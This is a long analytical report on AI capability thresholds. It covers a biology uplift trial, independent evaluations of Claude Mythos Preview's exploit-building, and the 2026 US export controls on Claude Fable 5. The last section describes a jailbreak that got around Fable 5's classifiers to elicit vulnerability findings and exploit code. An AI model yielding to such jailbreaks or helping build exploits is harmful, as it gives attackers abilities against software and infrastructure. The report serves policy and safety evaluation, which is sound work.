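The trial provides the most direct evidence about Claude Opus 4, which participants could use from the first day. Anthropic's label was about whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and the participants fit that description well. The trial is less direct evidence about ChatGPT agent, which was not among the models the researchers listed. It is still relevant because OpenAI's label was also about novices, and the internet without AI tools resembles the 2021 baseline that OpenAI uses.

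The result makes it less likely that these products had crossed the companies' thresholds. If a model could have reliably guided a science student through the work, many more than four people should have finished. But neither threshold quantifies the help required, so nobody can show that a 1.4-fold improvement is too small. The labels probably overstated what novices could achieve in the lab, although the trial does not prove that the labels were false alarms.

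The designations were still reasonable at the time. Models had overtaken experts on exams, and Anthropic's small planning trial had found a sizable gain. Outside experts would have given the companies little reassurance, since the typical forecaster expected models to more than double novices' success rate.

Companies applied the labels as a precaution, without claiming proof that the models were dangerous, and the trial's interval is too wide to settle the question. Small trials of difficult tasks usually leave such doubt, so a company that doesn't want to keep a label forever should state in advance which results would lead it to relax its safeguards and which would lead it to strengthen them.

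One of the trial's senior authors, in a post for METR, argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Classifiers take months to build, and using them early gives developers time to reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions their models refuse. The trial's schedule supports acting before results are available. Its results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

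The argument depends on the safeguards being easy to adjust. If a company restricts a model unnecessarily, scientists lose some useful help until it corrects the mistake, but a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot take them back. METR's post therefore limits its proposal for periodic trials to releases that developers can at least partly reverse.

### Whether experts matter more than novices

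Some biosecurity researchers think trials of novices test the wrong people. Someone with training knows what to ask and is more likely to notice a bad answer, so a model could help that person years before it helps a beginner. Past attackers also had relevant training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a US Army biodefense researcher.

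Novices are worth studying because there are many more of them than experts. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02% for 1,000 malicious novices, and from 5% to 10% for five malicious experts. The novices would account for 0.1 additional expected attacks and the experts for 0.25. With 5,000 such novices, the novices would account for 0.5 and be the larger concern. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so it would be a mistake to dismiss either group.

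Help for experts is a separate question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighboring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before. This could make the most capable people more dangerous even if it doesn't add to their number.

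There is less direct evidence about how much models help experts. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience did not significantly change how much models helped people grow cells, but all the participants had little experience. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that biologists with PhDs wrote better plans with a model than with the internet alone, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.37. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Because this was another test of planning, it does not show whether experts would also do better in a laboratory.

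Trials with experts are difficult to run. A postdoctoral researcher and a professor may both be experts but differ enormously in skill, so a trial would need many participants or would have to compare each person's work with and without a model. Experts are also harder to recruit than undergraduates, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established task. If the experts were working on something close to a real weapon, the study itself could be dangerous. For now, the evidence is weakest for experts, who may pose the greatest risk.

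### Newer models and later trials

The models in the laboratory trial are now old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of those models' mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on computer-based tasks that involve designing DNA fragments, evading DNA manufacturers' checks and automating laboratory work. Better advice would probably have helped some of the 31 people who chose the wrong DNA or method, but it might not have helped them complete the later tasks.

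After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected only a small change if researchers repeated the trial. Their median prediction for the success rate with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their earlier predictions had been too high, so they may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that models have also improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. Researchers do not appear to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models as of early December, so the low 2025 result is a poor reason to remove safeguards from current models.

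The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark, according to METR's post. Money is therefore not the main obstacle to repeating the trial, which also took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Active Site has said it intends to repeat and refine its study.

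Researchers have also begun to study hacking with large randomized trials. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial focused on attackers below expert level. Hacking is easier to study realistically than biology because participants can attack a practice network with the same kinds of tools a criminal would use.

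## Evidence from independent testing: Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

A government institute, university researchers, security companies and software maintainers have published results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. The results strongly support Anthropic's claim that the model was much better than its predecessors at building exploits. They leave more doubt about whether it was much better at finding software flaws.

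### What Anthropic claimed and restricted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Within a few weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic warned that other developers would soon have similar models and that the consequences for economies and public safety "could be severe".

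Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, but did not offer it to the public. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. This program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, many in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

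At first the public had little evidence besides Anthropic's own claims. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. Anthropic had partly anticipated this complaint. For many unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that it had them in April and has not altered them since.

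### Building exploits and attacking networks

An attacker needs both a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software, and an exploit that uses it. A defender can often repair the flaw without building an exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers wrote that exploit building had worried them most in their internal tests and was a main reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview.

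The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, so AISI had also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

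The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff watching for intruders and lacked common defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

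A network attack also requires skills such as scouting and planning, so it is only indirect evidence of a model's ability to build exploits. Two academic benchmarks from that spring measure this ability more directly. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and scores how much control the model gains over the target. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its choice, on 21 of the 41. No other model did so with the benchmark's standard tools, though one did so twice with custom tools.

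ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. This is a tenfold increase in two months, although Mythos Preview still failed most of the tasks. Some were probably impossible, since ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws would let an attacker run code. Unlike ExploitBench, the main ExploitGym test switched off standard security protections.

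Anthropic helped with both benchmarks and ran its own models on them, so neither is completely independent of the company. For ExploitBench, Anthropic gave its results and transcripts to the university researchers, who verified them. This is a much stronger check than a company's description of its own tests, because a program scores each exploit and other researchers can see how the model produced it.

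### Seven months ahead of trend

Different organizations had tested different models on different benchmarks, which made it hard to judge the size of the jump. The research group Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a modified version of the group's general method, which estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time:

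expected score = S(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here S is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and the slope sets how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model earns more credit for doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, and models don't all have to take the same tests.

Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the line would have reached seven months later. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was almost certainly ahead of trend, but how far ahead is quite uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The two intervals overlap slightly, so Mythos Preview was probably, though not certainly, the bigger jump on this index.

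Epoch AI chose the benchmarks and did the calculation, but it took many of the scores from AI companies' own publications. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks, and an Anthropic benchmark that involves stealing simulated funds from blockchain programs. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, notes that most evaluations of Mythos rely on reports from the developer and urges the US government to build its own capacity to test models. Still, AISI had no commercial interest in the outcome, and its results point the same way as Anthropic's.

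### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

In the spring, several commentators argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on most cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public and no disaster had followed, so Anthropic's restrictions seemed excessive. The comparison was fair given the results then available, but many of them came from an early checkpoint, a version of Mythos Preview saved before training finished. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a stronger version.

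AISI's results show how much this mattered. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer checkpoint, which AISI received after its first evaluation. The table gives the number of attempts in which each model took over the whole network. Cooling Tower is a second simulated network, which includes industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
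|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Each model had only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so six successes to three is weak evidence by itself. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence because no other model had completed that network.

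The models also looked alike because of saturation, which can hide even a large difference in ability. Suppose one model is one unit more capable than another on an index like Epoch AI's, with a slope of 1. They would score 98% and 95% on an easy benchmark three units below the weaker model, but 62% and 38% on a harder one halfway between the two models. Several of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were easy in this sense. So were the tasks AISI uses to track progress over time. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks and GPT-5.5 completed the same five, so AISI could not tell how far either model's ability extended beyond them.

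GPT-5.5's one clear advantage was its price. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), reports that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better at spotting flaws in source code but thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes. The essay concludes that Mythos Preview's general hacking ability was not far above GPT-5.5's, and that it led mainly in finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

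### A surge in recorded vulnerabilities

No benchmark was still hard enough to measure how well models find unknown flaws in source code, so Epoch AI used defenders' reports. It counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 major organizations had entered in CVE, the public system for numbering known flaws. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the figures to keep growing because flaws often take weeks to enter the public record.

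Anthropic's own update of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

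The model therefore found a very large number of real flaws. But the surge in discoveries doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than older models, because spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in usage, and OpenAI had started a similar program called Daybreak. If companies had spent as much running an older model on the same code, they might have found many of the same flaws.

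Price makes a fair comparison even harder, since IAPS estimates that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. If the older model had a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it scanned a program, five independent scans would have about a 67% chance of finding it, for the price of one scan with Mythos Preview. The newer model would be better value only if it found the flaw more than two-thirds of the time, or if it raised few enough false alarms to save people enough checking. The security researcher known as LiveOverflow ran a similar experiment. According to the penetration tester's essay, he found that smaller models could discover the same unknown flaws as large ones if he ran them several times, but he did not measure how many false alarms they raised.

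Firefox, Mozilla's browser, provides the best public comparison on a single program. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the software Mozilla had built around it. By his account, Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025, about 65 a month once it was using that software with Opus 4.6, and 423 in April. He concluded that both the model and the software had made a large difference.

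If 271 of Mozilla's 423 fixes in April came from Mythos Preview, the other 152 were still six times as many as in a typical month of 2025, so Mozilla was evidently searching much harder as well as using a better model. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but the model had not found any entirely new class of flaw.

### One flaw in curl

The most widely quoted evidence against Anthropic came from curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a scan that someone with access to the model ran for him. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. It judged three to be false positives, because they concerned behavior that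 curl's documentation already described, and one to be an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI's summary counts all four rejected findings as false positives.) Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools did.

Those earlier tools had already searched curl thoroughly. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI scanners from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including fixes for a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that the first tools had easier flaws to find, and that Mythos might do much better on other software. He also praised the report, which described about twenty other bugs with hardly any false positives, and he thought that modern AI tools in general were far better than traditional code analyzers.

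Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that models before Mythos Preview were already very good at finding flaws. Defenders of the model concluded instead that curl had been audited so well that little remained to find. Later finds don't fit that explanation well. According to Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, researchers found 18 more vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan. AISLE says it found six of them, and that researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. The single Mythos Preview scan had clearly missed a good deal. But the later finds came from many people working over a longer period, so they don't show that any one rival tool would have done better on the same day.

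### Small models and the flaws Anthropic showcased

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, also ran the best-known test of whether cheaper models could match Mythos Preview. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, took two flaws that Anthropic had publicized and gave the relevant pieces of code to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight, including one small enough to cost 11 cents per million tokens, found the simpler flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, another worked out part of it, and one labeled the code safe.

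The test was far easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced. AISLE gave each model the faulty function, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Anthropic had given its model a whole program and asked it to find a vulnerability. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search. He argues that a good system can narrow the search first and then pass small pieces of code to cheap models. AISLE also asked the models how an attack might work but did not have them build or carry out an exploit.

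At a reader's suggestion, AISLE then gave seven models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the test exposed a bigger weakness. Only one model recognized every time that the code was now safe, and four never did. A model that flags all code as vulnerable will catch every flaw, but on a large program its false alarms would far outnumber the real flaws it found, the same problem that limited detectors of GPT-2's text.

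Other companies tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings and got conflicting results. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files but no hints. According to the penetration tester's essay, none of them found either flaw. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the security company Vidoc got Opus 4.6 to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed each time. How testers set up the search evidently matters about as much as which model they use. This supports Fort's argument that a security tool's value lies largely in the system around the model, and it makes it risky to conclude from a single failure that a model lacks the ability.

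### Fewer false alarms

Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in finding vulnerabilities may be that people waste less time on its reports. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used it to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and thought its false-positive rate was better than human testers'. XBOW also praised its precision. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because the model is good at building exploits, since a model can test whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. The partners received free use of the model and may have wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so their praise should be given somewhat less weight.

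Definitions of a false alarm also vary. The outside firms that checked Anthropic's open-source findings confirmed that about nine in ten were real, but more than a third of all those they checked were either invalid or less serious than the model had estimated. Severity matters to maintainers because they must address a vulnerability urgently but can leave a minor bug for later. A model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them helps defenders only if it is good at identifying the ones that matter. By late May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and some had asked the company to slow down.

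### The skeptics' case

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Anthropic was presenting ordinary progress as a leap. He pointed out that researchers had been using language models to exploit known flaws since 2024, and that just two months before Mythos, Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. He also cited CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a gain he considered incremental.

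Newport was right that the capability was not new, since older models were already good at finding flaws. But the benchmark he used, CyberGym, was poorly suited to measuring a leap. It tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, and Epoch AI considers it nearly saturated. Even so, the failure rate on it fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The harder exploit benchmarks appeared only after he wrote. Newport also presented AISLE's experiment as two separate pieces of evidence, because Hugging Face's chief executive had described it online without making clear whose work it was.

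Some of the skeptics were objecting to claims that Anthropic had not made. As with GPT-2 in 2019, people repeating the developer's warning made the strongest claims. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman warned that a tool like Mythos would give every criminal and terrorist the ability to hack "any major infrastructure system". Wiblin told his audience in April that Mythos could "break into almost any computer on Earth", and later wrote that he regretted saying so. iPhones, for example, are so well protected that only the best state-backed hackers have shown they can break into them remotely. Even after finding serious flaws in a system, a hacker still has to combine enough of them to get in.

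A different objection is that the laboratory results, even if correct, may not matter much in practice. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that criminals and governments mostly use AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply, such as writing phishing emails, and that a significant gap remains between what a model can do in a laboratory and what attackers deploy. Many break-ins also need no exploit, because the intruder has a stolen password. This is a good reason not to treat the label as a forecast of harm, but a weaker argument against restricting the model, since attackers were not using Mythos-level tools in the spring of 2026 partly because Anthropic had not released them.

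Wiblin also thought that if GPT-5.5 was equally capable, the problem could be more urgent, because a second company had already reached the same level. He is right about the overall danger, but a label implying that one model is exceptional would still be misleading if a public model could do the same things.

### Since the wider release in June

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Mythos 5 and, for general use, a model of the same class called Claude Fable 5. By then, only selected defenders had had access to a model of this class for about two months, and most of the reported open-source flaws were probably still unpatched. US export controls soon interrupted access to both new models. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. For example,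 it completed 36.7% of a set of simulated attacks by the testing company Irregular, compared with 29.2% for its predecessor.

Other models have since caught up on exploit building, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. Open-weight models were also closing in. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best of them performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), a cybersecurity newsletter published by Lawfare, that this progress had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. His argument is about how long restrictions can help, and is not evidence that Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do in April.

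The most detailed public record of discovery since June again comes from curl. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects. In theory, the flaw let a malicious server run code on a user's computer, but curl's team thought a successful attack was unlikely. It was only the third flaw curl had rated that high since 2021, and the maintainers brought their next release forward by two weeks to fix it. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the release would also fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities. If the high-severity flaw was already in the code in May, the first Mythos scan missed it.

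The scanner's next batch, 45 reported vulnerabilities in curl in November, was less impressive. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created a vulnerability. Thus 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a security problem. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling a bug a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the gap. Anthropic does not appear to disclose which model the scanner uses, so neither result is a clean test of Mythos Preview or its successors.

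Since Stenberg dismissed the excitement in May, the invented AI reports that used to plague curl have practically disappeared. The maintainers instead received so many accurate reports that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to rest. By November 2026, they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl that year, and Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent. The people reporting them used many different tools, and AISLE was credited with 35 published vulnerabilities in total. Finding flaws with AI has turned out to be as important as Anthropic suggested, but it has depended much less on Anthropic's model.

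### Which parts of the label held up

Anthropic's claim about exploit building held up well. Mythos Preview could do things on ExploitBench that no other model could do with the same tools, AISI found it unusually capable in its own tests, and Epoch AI's index puts it ahead of the trend even at the low end of the interval. These results support the designation. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier Claude models, since Opus 4.6, the best of them, built about a tenth as many exploits on ExploitGym.

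The claim about discovery was right in absolute terms, because the model found thousands of serious flaws that outside reviewers confirmed or partners considered real. It remains unproven that the model was a large improvement over earlier ones. The Firefox figures suggest that it was, but the curl results and the AISLE and Vidoc tests suggest that much of the ability already existed. The comparison with "all but the most skilled humans" is also hard to verify, because it rests mainly on the impressions of partners such as Mozilla and not on testing the model against human experts.

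Anthropic had itself predicted a short lead. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, and the company released its own within three weeks. The restriction therefore made sense as a head start for defenders, although an old label on Mythos Preview is now of little use for comparing it with other models.

Researchers could still settle the question about discovery by testing Mythos Preview and several older models on a large program as it stood before April 2026. They would give each model the same budget and tools, then compare how many flaws each one finds that the program's maintainers have since confirmed. The many flaws patched this year would make a good answer key, provided the models had not seen the patches in training.

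## Evidence from comparison with weaker models: the 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Researchers had found a jailbreak, and officials believed it gave users dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic then gave eight weaker models the most serious task in the researchers' report, and all eight completed it. If that result is right, the jailbreak as reported gave attackers no new abilities, even though the underlying model was one of the best hacking tools.

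### From release to reinstatement

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers blocked most requests that looked like hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

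Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the two spoke that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials with concerns that evening and the next morning.

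On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A senior White House official later said the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic denied this and said the government had set a deadline without giving details of the threat. Politico reported both accounts in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

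The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, probably because the government could choose who used it. On June 30 Lutnick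 withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

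The letter relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses he meant.

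The main legal dispute was over the meaning of "export". Fable 5 runs on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so users exchange text with the model but never receive its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have also proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that they think it lacks that power now.

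The department also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. That rule would cover a foreign engineer who handles the model's weights, but it is much less clear that it covers a foreigner who types a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a question an export when the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing a program an export.

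Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Whether the department had the authority to impose the controls is a separate question from whether the model was dangerous.

### A powerful model and a limited jailbreak

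The order covered two possible dangers, the hacking ability of the underlying model and what users could get from the version with safeguards. The evidence for the first was strong. Mythos Preview had already shown an exceptional ability to build exploits, and Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking. In June a US official said that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, during tests with intelligence agencies (Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026)). Senator Mark Warner had said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official cautioned that the model had not necessarily exploited the flaws in that time. In July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 was one of three models that had broken into real organizations' systems during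 tests (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)).

None of this shows what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and some jailbreaks only get the model to answer these harmless requests. Others unlock one dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in the mildest group.

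The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the government restricted Mythos 5, whose approved users could already use it for hacking tasks without a jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that the administration had approved 111 organizations to receive Mythos. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

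A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access during their talks about the jailbreak. If the government's main concern was who could use Mythos, testing the Fable jailbreak could not have resolved that concern.

### The same tasks on eight weaker models

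Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how someone could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported two results when it gave these tasks to other models:

- **Finding the vulnerabilities.** Many less capable models found the same ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.
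- **Demonstrating the exploit.** All eight models tested produced the same demonstration. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most informative comparison on the list because it was a small, inexpensive model that had been public for months. An attacker could have gotten the same code from Haiku without jailbreaking Fable 5, so the jailbreak provided almost no uplift for this task.

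A comparison like this measures what the jailbreak added on the tasks in the report, not the model's full ability. Two models can perform similarly on easy tasks even when one is much more capable, as happened in the early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

The flaws in Amazon's report seem to have been fairly easy. Some were already publicly known, and the researchers had planted others, according to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report. Anthropic's comparison therefore shows that the report contained no evidence of unusual hacking ability, but it doesn't rule out that the same technique could have released such an ability on harder targets.

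*The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, proposes an experiment that would settle this. Testers would choose real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know what to look for would then attack the software using Fable 5 and the jailbreak, while others tried with the weaker models. Mowshowitz expected no uplift. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test.

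Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong reason to want this result, because the restrictions had taken its newest models off the market. It named the models it tested but published no success rates, numbers of attempts or transcripts, so readers can't tell how reliably those models succeeded. Anthropic said it had reviewed the evidence with the government and with Amazon, and neither appears to have published results that contradict the comparison.

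### What outside experts could confirm

The best outside support comes from Moussouris, whose company, Luta Security, helps organizations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic gave her Amazon's report to review. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. She concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work and that a guardrail blocking such work would make the model worse at repairing software. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified.

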